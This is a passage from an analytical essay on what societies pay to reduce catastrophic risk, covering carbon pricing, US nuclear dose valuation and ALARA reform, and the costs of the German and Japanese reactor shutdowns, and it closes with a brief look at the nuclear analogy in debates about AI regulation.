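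Some risk would probably remain even at 450 parts per million. Greenhouse gases would then be about 1.6 times their pre-industrial level, enough to cause 0.68 times as much warming as a doubling. A climate sensitivity above 7.3°C would therefore still lead to 5°C of warming, the low end of what Martin and Pindyck call catastrophic. On Weitzman's reading of the 22 studies, the chance of a sensitivity that high is just under 5 per cent. Much of the warming would come after 2100, so 5 per cent is a high estimate of the remaining risk this century.

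The table also uses a lower starting risk of 5 to 10 per cent by 2100, which Martin and Pindyck draw from the same studies. The last column sums the yearly payments over 55 years for the first two rows and 85 years for the others, assuming the discount rate equals the growth rate.

| Risk without policy | Risk with policy | Cost per point, each year | Cost per point, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% within 55 years | 0% | 0.20% of consumption | 11% of a year's consumption |
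| 20% within 55 years | 5% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 10% by 2100 | 0% | 0.40% | 34% |
| 10% by 2100 | 5% | 0.80% | 68% |
| 5% by 2100 | 0% | 0.80% | 68% |

Using the IPCC's more recent cost estimates for limiting warming to 2°C would lower all these prices by roughly a third to two-thirds. These are prices for avoiding a loss of a fifth of consumption, so they can't be compared directly with the price of reducing extinction risk from AI by one percentage point.

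How much risk a policy must remove to justify its cost depends heavily on risk aversion. By Martin and Pindyck's method, a policy must remove about 17 of the 20 points of risk to break even at a risk aversion of 2, so one that leaves 5 points in place is not worth its cost. At a risk aversion of 4, removing about 3 points is enough.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. Martin and Pindyck chose 20 per cent as a pessimistic figure and describe their numbers as speculative. The studies behind the lower figures are old. In 2021 the IPCC judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance that it is above 5°C. Weitzman gave the same chance to a sensitivity above 7°C. Expected emissions have also fallen. If emissions follow a path that would cause 2.5°C of warming at a sensitivity of 3°C, warming would reach 5°C only if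 sensitivity were about 6°C, so the risk this century is probably below 5 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent, and removing it still cost 4 per cent of consumption, the cost per percentage point of risk removed would be ten times that in the first row. But the total cost would probably be lower too, since countries have already made some of the cuts.

No government has charged these prices, so they don't show what a society has actually given up to reduce the risk. The carbon prices that governments do charge raise revenue equal to only about 0.1 per cent of world output. A country may pay little even if its citizens place a high value on avoiding catastrophe, because it bears the whole cost of cutting its emissions and gets only a fraction of the protection.

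No one can tell how much of an existing carbon price is an insurance premium against catastrophe, because the same tonne of avoided emissions lowers the chance of 5°C of warming, prevents some deaths in ordinary heatwaves and protects some crops. A government that charges $68 a tonne gets all three benefits, and it might charge the same if the chance of catastrophe were zero.

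## Nuclear safety rules: the official price of avoided radiation and the price paid

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, publishes the amount it thinks worth spending to spare people a given dose of radiation. Unlike a carbon price, this price is for safety alone. Power companies and governments have often paid far more.

### The price of a person-rem

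A rem is a unit of radiation dose that allows for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. A person-rem is one rem received by one person. If 1,000 people each receive 0.01 rem, their collective dose is 10 person-rem. The NRC calculates its price from the value of a statistical life (VSL):

price per person-rem = VSL × risk of harm per person-rem

In 1995 the NRC multiplied a VSL of $3 million by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 to get $2,190, which it rounded to $2,000. *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* (NRC, 2022) revised both inputs. It used a VSL of $9.0 million and a risk of 5.8 in 10,000, which give $5,220, or $5,200 after rounding, in 2014 dollars. The two risk figures are not directly comparable, because the old one included non-fatal cancers and severe hereditary effects, while the new one counts only cancer deaths.

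The $2,000 price stayed the same for about two decades while other prices rose. The agency now adjusts it every year for inflation and income growth. NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* gives $7,300 in 2025 dollars, based on a VSL of $12.6 million, with low and high estimates of $4,300 and $10,700.

A risk of 5.8 in 10,000 means one expected death for every 1,724 person-rem. That number does the same job as the tonnes of carbon dioxide per death in climate policy:

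implied cost per life = cost per person-rem × 1,724

A power station that spends $50,000 to spare its workers 2 person-rem pays $25,000 for each, or about $43 million per life.

An older official price is also still in force. At a 1974 hearing on routine releases from reactors, estimates of the value of avoiding one person-rem ranged from $10 to $980. The NRC says it found no consensus and adopted $1,000 as an interim value in 1975. Companies must still use that figure when they design systems for radioactive waste, although consumer prices have risen about sixfold since. If releases are already very low, a company can refuse further controls that cost more than $1,000 per person-rem avoided, or $1.7 million per life saved. The NRC values a life at $12.6 million when it analyses a new rule.

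The two prices haven't always covered the same losses. In 1985 NRC staff redefined the $1,000 to cover all the harm an accident does outside the plant, including property damage. Since 1995 the price has covered only health, and analysts estimate property damage separately.

### When the regulator may consider cost

The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public and must decide what that requires without considering cost. A federal appeals court confirmed this in 1987. If a reactor falls short of the standard, its owner has to fix it, whatever the cost per life saved.

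The agency may also require improvements beyond adequate protection, but for these it weighs the cost. It can order such a change to an existing plant, known as a backfit, only if the change would substantially increase safety or security and the benefits justify the expense. A change that makes a plant only very slightly safer therefore fails the test, even if it costs little per life saved. According to the *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the agency began analysing costs and benefits in 1976, although no law required it to.

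Suppose an old reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose people nearby to 5 million person-rem and do $50 billion of damage to property. A $10 million filter would halve that chance for the 30 years the reactor has left. On average, it would avoid 25 person-rem a year, valued at $182,500, and $250,000 a year of property damage. Over 30 years these benefits add up to about $13 million, but the NRC discounts future benefits. They are worth $8.5 million at a discount rate of 3 per cent and $5.4 million at 7 per cent, so the filter isn't worth its cost at either rate.

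The accident in this example would eventually kill about 2,900 people, but the filter avoids only 0.4 expected deaths. At the standard price, preventing those deaths is worth the same as preventing an equal number of cancers from routine leaks, with no premium for avoiding a catastrophe. NRC staff may use a higher price when people would receive large doses quickly, but that is because each rem is then more dangerous.

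So the official price applies only to safety beyond the required minimum. It doesn't measure what Americans pay for the minimum itself, which may be most of what they spend on nuclear safety.

### As low as reasonably achievable

A nuclear worker in the United States may receive a radiation dose of up to 5 rem a year. When the NRC last thoroughly revised its dose limits, in 1991, it set this one so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation would be about the same as the risk of death in other industries. This is close to Starr's idea of judging a new technology by the risks people already run.

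Even when doses are below the limits, plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep them "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. The NRC defines this as making every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the limits as is practical, given the available technology and the costs and benefits of improvements. A plant might have to install a $20,000 shield that spares its workers 10 person-rem, but it could decline to buy a $1 million robot that does the same.

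ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. The American Institute of Physics explains that if every dose does some harm, every reduction does some good. The single price per person-rem needs the same assumption. It treats 1,724 people who receive 1 rem each and 172,400 people who receive 0.01 rem each as equally serious, because each group suffers one expected death. If 0.01 rem were harmless, protecting the second group would save nobody and would not be worth any money.

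Researchers can't measure the risk of low doses directly by counting cancers. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the NRC points out that about 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, which is 20,000 deaths in a group of 100,000 people. A dose of 1 rem to each person would add 58 deaths, but chance alone typically changes the total by more than 100, and differences in smoking and diet can change it much more. Scientists therefore estimate the risk by studying people who received higher doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, and extrapolating downwards.

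Idaho National Laboratory's *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* argues that the rules may be too cautious, because studies have consistently failed to find statistically significant harm below 10 rem when people receive the dose slowly. That is weak evidence of safety if the studies could not have detected the expected harm. The NRC cites a 2020 review of low-dose research that concluded any threshold for harm is no higher than 1 rem. Cells repair damaged DNA, so the risk at very low doses could well be smaller than the model implies, but no other model has enough support to replace it.

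The NRC reached the same view in 2021, when it denied three petitions to abandon the linear model (NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021)). The petitioners thought low doses were good for people. They wanted to double the limit for workers to 10 rem a year and raise the public's limit to the same level.

### Gross disproportion

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted this phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway. It held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers must therefore take some precautions that cost more than their benefits are worth.

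The law sets no number for gross disproportion. British regulators value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, and have suggested in guidance multiplying the benefits by about 2 when the risk to the public is low and by up to 10 when it is high. A nuclear operator might then have to spend between £4 million and £20 million per death prevented. The upper figure is more than $25 million, twice what the NRC would consider justified, even though Britain's official value of a life is much lower than America's. Comparing only the official values would wrongly suggest that Britain always requires less spending on safety.

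The test is attractive when estimates of risk are poor. If engineers have underestimated the chance of an accident by a factor of three, a precaution that seemed to cost three times its benefits was worth its cost. But when the estimates are already cautious, the multiplier adds a second margin of safety.

### What plants and governments have paid

American nuclear companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a person-rem, and their benchmarks generally far exceed the official price, according to the NRC. Safety isn't the only reason they spend this much. A welder who reaches the annual dose limit can't work in radioactive areas for the rest of the year, so the plant has to find another. If a plant will pay $20,000 to avoid a person-rem but saves $10,000 on replacement labour, the implied cost is $17 million per life, not $34 million. Companies may also pay to avoid trouble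 with inspectors. Their benchmarks are therefore an unreliable guide to the value anyone puts on the lives saved.

Tammy Tengs and colleagues found much higher prices in their 1995 survey of 587 American life-saving measures. The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year saved, in 1993 dollars. Among measures that control toxic substances, including radiation, the median was $2.8 million. Emission standards for nuclear power stations cost about $100 million or more per life-year, while reducing radon, a natural radioactive gas, in the worst-affected homes cost less than $10,000. Across the survey, costs ranged from net savings to more than $10 billion per life-year.

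The standards for power stations probably looked so expensive because the stations already released very little radiation, which left few deaths to prevent. The survey also covered both measures that the country had adopted and measures that had only been analysed or proposed, so a high figure doesn't prove that anyone agreed to pay that price. Even so, the survey shows that American spending on safety followed no common price, since $100 million would have bought over 2,000 life-years at the median cost.

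Governments have also spent heavily on moving people away after accidents. If relocation costs $100,000 per person and spares each person 5 rem, it costs $20,000 per person-rem, or $34 million per life saved. Philip Thomas and colleagues studied the actual relocations in a series of 2017 papers using the J-value, which divides the cost of a precaution by the most it is reasonable to pay for the extra life expectancy. A J-value above 1 means the precaution costs too much.

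The Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and another 220,000 people had to move after 1990. Thomas and colleagues found that moving between 26 and 62 per cent of the first group was worth the cost. They could not justify moving anyone in the second group, or the long-term relocation of 160,000 people after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

These results depend on dose estimates that officials did not have on the first day, so they don't show that a brief evacuation would have been wrong. The second Chernobyl relocation is harder to defend, because officials had four years to measure the contamination before it. The J-value also counts only the life expectancy lost to radiation. Some families might have refused to stay in a contaminated town whatever the expected dose, or found that its shops and schools had closed. Moving them may therefore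 have had benefits beyond a lower risk of cancer, although the move could also damage their health.

The British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in 2025 that protecting fish from the cooling system of the new Hinkley Point C power station was costing about £700 million. The Taskforce expected this to save about one salmon every 12 years and a few hundred other fish a year, though conservation groups disputed how it had counted the costs and benefits. At £2 million per death prevented, spending £700 million on human safety would be worthwhile if it saved 350 lives. The fish protection raises the price of nuclear electricity, although the cost comes from environmental law rather than radiation rules. The Taskforce thought that the safety rules also encouraged excessive caution, and it asked for clearer guidance on which risks are tolerable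 and which costs are proportionate.

### The American reforms

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the final rules an 18-month deadline, which expired on 23 November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that in March the agency was still promising to meet it. But Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), updated in September, put the final radiation rule at 17 February 2027 and a companion rule on reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting at 26 February.

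Other changes have moved faster. The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)). Companies applying to build a commercial reactor can now use test data from government demonstration projects, but they must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the one tested.

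The proposed radiation rule would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", under which precautions become stricter as doses rise towards the limit. It would keep the linear model and the existing basic dose limits. Workers could exceed the annual limit in some years if their dose over several years stayed within a separate limit, and companies could apply for higher dose limits for the public in particular cases. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* explains that existing licensees would not have to change their programmes.

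Under ALARA, a plant that can avoid a person-rem for $100 should do so, however low its doses already are. Under the graded approach, it could skip this if it had taken the precautions required for its dose level. The rule would thus end the attempt to pay a consistent price for each avoided dose.

The NRC defends this by arguing that ALARA no longer has a limit in practice, because companies and inspectors have come to expect a plant to use any available way to reduce doses, whether or not it is worth the money. Inspectors can also enforce such a vague duty unevenly. In 2021 the agency defended ALARA by saying it required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It says that is still true, but it now thinks another clarification would not change habits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, expects little change at large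 existing reactors but thinks clearer requirements could help companies build new, smaller ones faster. If he is right, the main benefit would come from power stations that the present rules delay or prevent.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency has confirmed the science behind the linear model while proposing to remove ALARA, the principle that follows from it. By the NRC's own risk figure, a worker who received the 5 rem limit every year for 30 years would have a nearly 9 per cent chance of dying from the radiation, compared with under 1 per cent at 0.5 rem a year. The limit alone therefore leaves a large risk, and ALARA is one reason few workers receive doses near it.

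The NRC replies in its press release that the limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects, and that ALARA can add cost and complexity "without a measurable safety benefit". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the review the agency itself cites, which puts any threshold for harm at no more than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The second is true but is weak evidence that ALARA has no benefit, since nobody could measure 58 extra deaths among 20,000. The agency argues more convincingly that companies and the remaining rules will keep doses low without ALARA. That is plausible for existing plants, whose operators have the equipment and want to keep their workers below the limit. It is harder to judge for companies that have yet to build a reactor.

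Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) asks the NRC to quantify the benefits of the change and consider less disruptive options. One such option would be to bar inspectors from demanding any measure that costs more than the official price of $7,300 per person-rem avoided. That would stop the excessive spending the agency complains about and keep the cheap precautions.

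We can also use the official price to calculate how much extra radiation would cancel out the savings. The NRC expects the rule to save the industry $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and itself $704,000, or about $10.5 million in all. Its summary of costs and benefits gives no figure for any increase in doses. At $7,300 per person-rem, the savings would be cancelled out by about 1,400 extra person-rem a year, which would cause 0.8 expected deaths. If 14,000 workers each received an extra 0.1 rem a year, a fiftieth of the annual limit, the rule would do about as much harm as good. At the NRC's high price of $10,700 per person-rem, fewer than 10,000 workers would be enough.

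The estimated savings of $9.53 million a year are also surprisingly small. The industry should save much more if companies spend far more than $7,300 to avoid each person-rem and the new rule would stop them. The NRC may expect most companies to carry on as before, in which case doses would hardly rise either, or the excessive spending may be less common than the agency suggests. Either way, the case for the reform depends mostly on whether it would lead to new reactors, a benefit that the $9.53 million may not include.

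## Nuclear power forgone: lost output and deaths from the alternatives

When a nuclear power station closes or is never built, other power stations supply most of the electricity it would have produced. If those burn coal or gas, their pollution kills people every year, even without an accident. A policy that protects people from reactors can therefore cost money and cause more deaths than it prevents.

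The formula for the implied cost per life gives misleading results in such a case. Suppose a policy costs $2 billion and causes 1,000 more deaths than it prevents. Dividing the cost by minus 1,000 gives −$2 million per life saved. A policy that costs twice as much and causes the same net number of deaths gives −$4 million, which wrongly makes it look better. A policy that saves both $2 billion and 1,000 lives also gives −$2 million. Since the formula doesn't give a positive cost per life, an analyst has to report the money and the deaths separately, or put a value on the deaths and add it to the cost.

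### Germany's phase-out

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, the German parliament decided to close eight reactors at once and the other nine by the end of 2022. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects of closing roughly the first half of this capacity. To separate these effects from changes in fuel prices, demand and the number of wind farms, they used hourly records to train a machine-learning model that predicts how much each power station produces under given conditions. They then ran the model as if the closed reactors were still supplying power. The difference between actual and predicted output shows which plants replaced the lost power and how much their running costs and pollution rose.

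The published version of the study puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, according to Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*. Most of this comes from deaths that coal pollution caused. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study from a group that researches the effects of AI, gives a breakdown:

- $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs
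- $1.8 billion a year in climate damage
- 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution
- a gain of $0.2 billion a year from less nuclear waste and accident risk

These figures probably come from the 2019 working paper, and they don't fit the published range easily. Operating costs and climate damage alone come to about €3 billion, so even the top of the range leaves only about €5 billion for deaths, or €4.5 million for each of the 1,100. At the American VSL of $14.1 million, those deaths would add $15.5 billion a year, so the published version must count fewer deaths, value each at far less, or include lower costs of other kinds.

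The accident risk could have been larger than $0.2 billion a year. The world has run about 400 reactors for the 40 years since the mid-1980s and has had two very large accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one for every 8,000 years of reactor operation, or one every 1,000 years for eight German reactors. If such an accident cost €500 billion in damage and lives, closing the eight would avert an expected loss of €0.5 billion a year. For the closures to break even, the accident would have to cost at least €3 trillion, most of a year's German output.

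A cost-benefit analysis of this kind leaves out people's dread of a nuclear accident. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* defends the phase-out as a question of risk preferences and cites a survey in which 82 per cent of Germans supported it after Fukushima. But Jarvis and his co-authors pointed out that the public understood little about the harm from air pollution, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. People who didn't know about the deaths from coal can't have been accepting them in exchange for a lower risk of an accident.

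The harm also shrank over time. Loiacono and colleagues built a "synthetic Germany" from a weighted average of European countries that kept their reactors, choosing the weights to match German emissions before the phase-out. Germany's emissions from fossil fuels then fell by less than synthetic Germany's. The gap began to narrow in 2017 and had disappeared by 2023, because Germany was adding wind and solar power faster. Multiplying 1,100 deaths by all the years since 2011 would therefore overstate the toll.

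*German energy transition* goes further, arguing that the phase-out sped up investment in renewables and so didn't raise emissions overall. But Germany could have built the same wind farms, kept its reactors and closed coal plants instead. Compared with that alternative, the phase-out was still causing deaths in 2023.

The effect on electricity prices is less certain. In early forecasts, wholesale prices rose by up to 12 per cent, but later studies found smaller effects, and one found none. Jarvis and his co-authors did find higher prices, which raised most producers' profits at consumers' expense. This was a transfer between Germans, so it doesn't count as lost output. The growth forgone is closer to the $1.6 billion in operating costs, or about 0.04 per cent of German output.

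### Japan's shutdown

Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the accident. Replacing their output with imported fuel cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65 per cent of GDP, roughly 15 times the German share. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how the higher electricity prices affected health.

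Each region of Japan had one electricity company, which needed a ministry's permission to change its prices. Prices therefore rose in a few large steps that had little to do with local demand. By the end of 2014 they had risen by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, which used to get 28 per cent of its power from reactors, and by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no reactors. A 10 per cent price rise led households to use about 3 per cent less electricity two months later, once they had seen their bills. Most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating.

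Neidell and colleagues then compared monthly deaths in 21 large cities. Freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more, mainly through heart and circulatory disease. At milder temperatures the price made no clear difference, which supports the explanation that people were heating their homes less. They estimate 1,280 extra deaths in four years, or more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the same way.

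They compare this with the toll of the Fukushima accident: 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The extra winter deaths exceed that toll only when extrapolated to the whole country. More importantly, stopping the other reactors could only prevent another accident, not undo the first. If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

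The figure of 4,500 may also be too high. Okinawa lost no reactors, but its prices still rose by 14 per cent, partly because oil had become more expensive. If fuel costs would have raised prices by 14 per cent everywhere even without the shutdown, then the shutdown caused only 24 of the 38 percentage points of the increase in Tokyo and 15 of the 29 in the Kansai region around Osaka, and between half and two-thirds of the deaths. But the estimate leaves out deaths from dirtier air and any winter deaths after 2014, when prices were still well above their old level.

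### Reactors that nobody built after Chernobyl

Estimates for plants that were never built are much larger and much less reliable. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power station. The number of operating reactors grew quickly until the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and slowly afterwards. They extended the earlier trend and estimated that the accident had reduced the world's total by 389 plants, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. They then used satellite measurements to estimate how much each plant reduces air pollution. By this estimate, the missing plants would have saved 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States.

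The timing is a problem for this argument because reactors took many years to build, so a sudden drop in reactor startups after 1986 must mostly reflect decisions made before the Chernobyl accident. American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, so Chernobyl can hardly explain why so few American plants opened in the decade after it.

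The estimated benefit per plant, more than 800,000 years of life, also looks too large. A typical large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, and AI Impacts puts coal's toll at 25 deaths per TWh, so replacing coal would save about 200 lives a year. Over the 38 years since Chernobyl, at ten years of life per victim, that is about 76,000 years, less than a tenth of the estimate. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy*, the source of the coal figure, warns that its death rates for fossil fuels are probably too low, but a tenfold error would be surprising.

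Makarin and colleagues caution against taking the 318 million literally, and they couldn't put a value on the meltdowns that having fewer reactors may have prevented. They also found that old plants kept running past their planned retirement dates because few new ones replaced them, and that such plants are more likely to have accidents. So the slowdown may have left people with riskier reactors as well as dirtier air.

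### Why American reactors became so expensive

The United States stopped building reactors because they became too expensive, not because of a government decision. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, according to AI Impacts. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that the cost of building one, before interest, more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest, whereas most technologies get cheaper with experience.

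For one of these designs, 72 per cent of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. One reason was that new safety rules were repeatedly introduced during construction, and crews had to redo their work. But a badly planned project also needs more engineers and supervisors, so the 72 per cent doesn't measure the effect of regulation.

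Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate the reasons why the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the rise to inspectors and other safety staff who slowed work on the site, and another 30 per cent to research and redesign, including a new cooling system that needed a much thicker steel shell. They attribute the remaining 40 per cent to a decline in performance that no rule had directly required. In interviews, workers said they spent three-quarters of their scheduled hours unproductively, often because they were waiting for tools and materials or crews got in each other's way.

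The total effect of regulation was probably larger than 30 per cent, since some of the redesign was for safety and constant rule changes can demoralise a workforce. But the containment's direct costs are only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the rest of the plant.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method and attributes a smaller share of the extra cost to the regulator. It compares two reference reactors from 1987, one typical of its time and one that builders had managed well. The typical one cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. In the paper's model, the design and management team caused 41 per cent of that difference, construction subcontractors 26 per cent, the regulator 22 per cent and equipment suppliers 11 per cent. These shares depend on assumptions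 about how competent each party was. Both reactors had to meet the 1987 safety rules, so the 22 per cent excludes whatever those rules added to the cost of both.

Delay is expensive too, though its cost is easy to exaggerate. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calculates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, at a 7 per cent cost of capital. That would be right if the company had already spent the full $10 billion, but before construction it has spent only a small part of it. A year's delay midway through construction costs far more than a year's delay beforehand.

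Weak demand reduced the number of reactors more than it raised the cost of each. Electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and coal was a strong competitor. By 1983 companies had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45 per cent of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40 per cent of the American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania.

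South Korea and China avoided the rise in costs. *Can America Build Nuclear Again Part 1*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that building costs fell by about 40 per cent in South Korea between its first reactor and its latest. In China they fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,300. Nuclear plants therefore don't have to become more expensive to build, but the comparison can't separate the effect of lighter regulation from that of experienced crews and repeated designs.

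### Testing AI Impacts' estimate

AI Impacts estimates that each year, American nuclear regulation costs the country tens of billions of dollars and leads to thousands or tens of thousands of deaths. It assumes that under better rules, a fifth of American electricity, or 800 TWh a year, would come from new reactors instead of coal or gas. Nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal and cost about the same as gas.

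| Fuel that reactors replace | Direct saving per year | Climate damage avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | about $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Gas | almost none | about $20 billion | 2,400 |

The number of deaths therefore differs by a factor of eight depending on the fuel. Coal was the main alternative when American companies stopped ordering reactors, so the first row is the better guide to the 1980s and 1990s. By 2022 coal produced only a fifth of American electricity, and replacing 800 TWh of coal power with new reactors would have meant closing every coal plant in the country. The more gas power the reactors replaced instead, the closer the number of deaths would be to the second row.

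The $20 saving is harder to defend because it assumes that regulation caused the whole difference between American and South Korean construction costs. AI Impacts starts from an American cost of $150 per MWh, of which construction makes up $120. South Korea builds reactors for a quarter as much, which would bring the total down to $60. The next table shows how the saving changes if regulation caused only part of that $90 difference. Coal and gas prices are the midpoints of the ranges AI Impacts gives.

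| Share of the $90 that rules caused | Cost of nuclear power without it | Compared with coal at $115 | Compared with gas at $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | $60 | $55 cheaper | $5 dearer |
| 60 per cent | $96 | $19 cheaper | $41 dearer |
| 30 per cent | $123 | $8 dearer | $68 dearer |

AI Impacts' estimate of the saving over coal is about right if rules caused 60 per cent of the difference. If they caused 30 per cent, the share that Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute to safety staff on the site, reactors would still be more expensive than coal, so few companies would have built them and better rules alone would have saved few lives. Reactors would not be cheaper than gas even if rules had caused the whole difference.

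Looser rules might also have led to more accidents. AI Impacts uses a rate of 0.03 deaths per TWh for nuclear power, which reflects the record of reactors under the rules they had. But reactors would have to be about 100 times as deadly to kill as many people per TWh as gas, and about 800 times as deadly to match coal. It is therefore much more certain that reactors would have saved lives than that regulation stopped anyone from building them. This comparison of deaths leaves out the cost of abandoned land and property, which can be very large even when an accident kills few people.

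### The nuclear analogy in debates about AI

People who oppose strict rules for AI often cite nuclear power as a warning. Voters blame a regulator for an accident but not for the deaths from coal smoke that an unbuilt reactor would have prevented. The regulator therefore keeps tightening its rules until nuclear power stops growing, and coal smoke kills more people than reactor accidents would have. An AI regulator would have the same incentive, because nobody can name the patients who would have lived if AI had produced a new drug sooner.

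AI Impacts studies technologies that societies gave up despite strong incentives to use them, and it concludes from the same history that technological development isn't inevitable. But a country can succeed in stopping a technology and still be worse off for it.

One reply to the warning is that regulation was only one cause of the American slowdown, alongside poor management, falling productivity and weak demand. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* suggests that many supporters of nuclear power play down regulation because they dislike deregulation. That may be true of some, but the evidence from construction sites doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The reply is a good answer to the claim that licensing or reporting rules alone would stop AI. It is a much weaker answer to warnings about a ban or a pause, which would stop development directly. The German closures are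 a better precedent for a ban or a pause, because the government's decision clearly caused the loss.

Another reply is that an accident can itself stop a technology. German and Japanese reactors were running cheaply in 2011, so rising construction costs did not force them to close. Italy shut all four of its reactors by 1990, after a referendum that followed Chernobyl. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and Makarin and colleagues found that these donations were associated with more votes against nuclear power. An industry that wants to grow may therefore need rules strict enough to prevent a first disaster at even its most careless company.

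Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, make the largest claim of this kind. They estimate that without Three Mile Island the United States would have 200 more reactors and would have avoided 2.3 million deaths from air pollution. They answer Hultman and Koomey by noting that companies cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. That is good evidence that the accident made things worse. In their scenario, however, reactors also become three times as powerful and supply 94 per cent of American electricity. France, which set out to replace oil with nuclear power, gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and American orders had almost stopped the year before the accident.

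An accident doesn't always lead a country to close its reactors. France kept its own after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Strict rules don't always prevent accidents either, but a specific precaution might have prevented the one at Fukushima. The plant stood 10 metres above the sea behind a 5.7-metre wall, and waves of up to 14 metres flooded the generators that powered its cooling. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre wall and shut down safely. Japan spent about 12 trillion yen over four years to replace the electricity from its reactors. If a higher wall would have prevented the accident, it would have been worth building at almost any plausible price, even if it had saved no lives.

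## Comparing the three cases on one scale

Closing reactors cost Germany and Japan money and probably led to more deaths, while carbon prices in Europe save lives at a few hundred thousand dollars per life. The table below compares these cases in 2025 dollars, using a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. With the US health department's VSL of $14.1 million, every ratio would be about 30 per cent lower.

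The best evidence on nuclear rules in practice is what power companies say they will spend to avoid a dose of radiation. Andresz, Jobert and Schieber (2020), in *The values and the uses of the reference monetary value*, surveyed operators and regulators in 21 countries. The survey covered 220 reactors, 176 of which had a set value for avoided doses. Converted back from euros, the American values ran from about $5,000 to $80,000 per person-rem, a unit of collective dose. The power company Exelon used $20,000 at the plants it ranked best for radiation protection and $80,000 at those it ranked worst. These values are only benchmarks, and operators often go ahead with a project that costs more.

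The pandemic prices are slightly lower than those in the earlier table because they use actual American output in 2020, adjusted for inflation. The pandemic and nuclear rows count domestic deaths, while the carbon row counts deaths worldwide.

| Case | Output given up | Risk removed | Cost per life | Ratio to $10 million | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, all US precautions | $1.05 trillion | 0.46 to 1.7 million deaths | $0.6 to $2.3 million | 0.06 to 0.23 | High: about $7 million with a later count of the dead |
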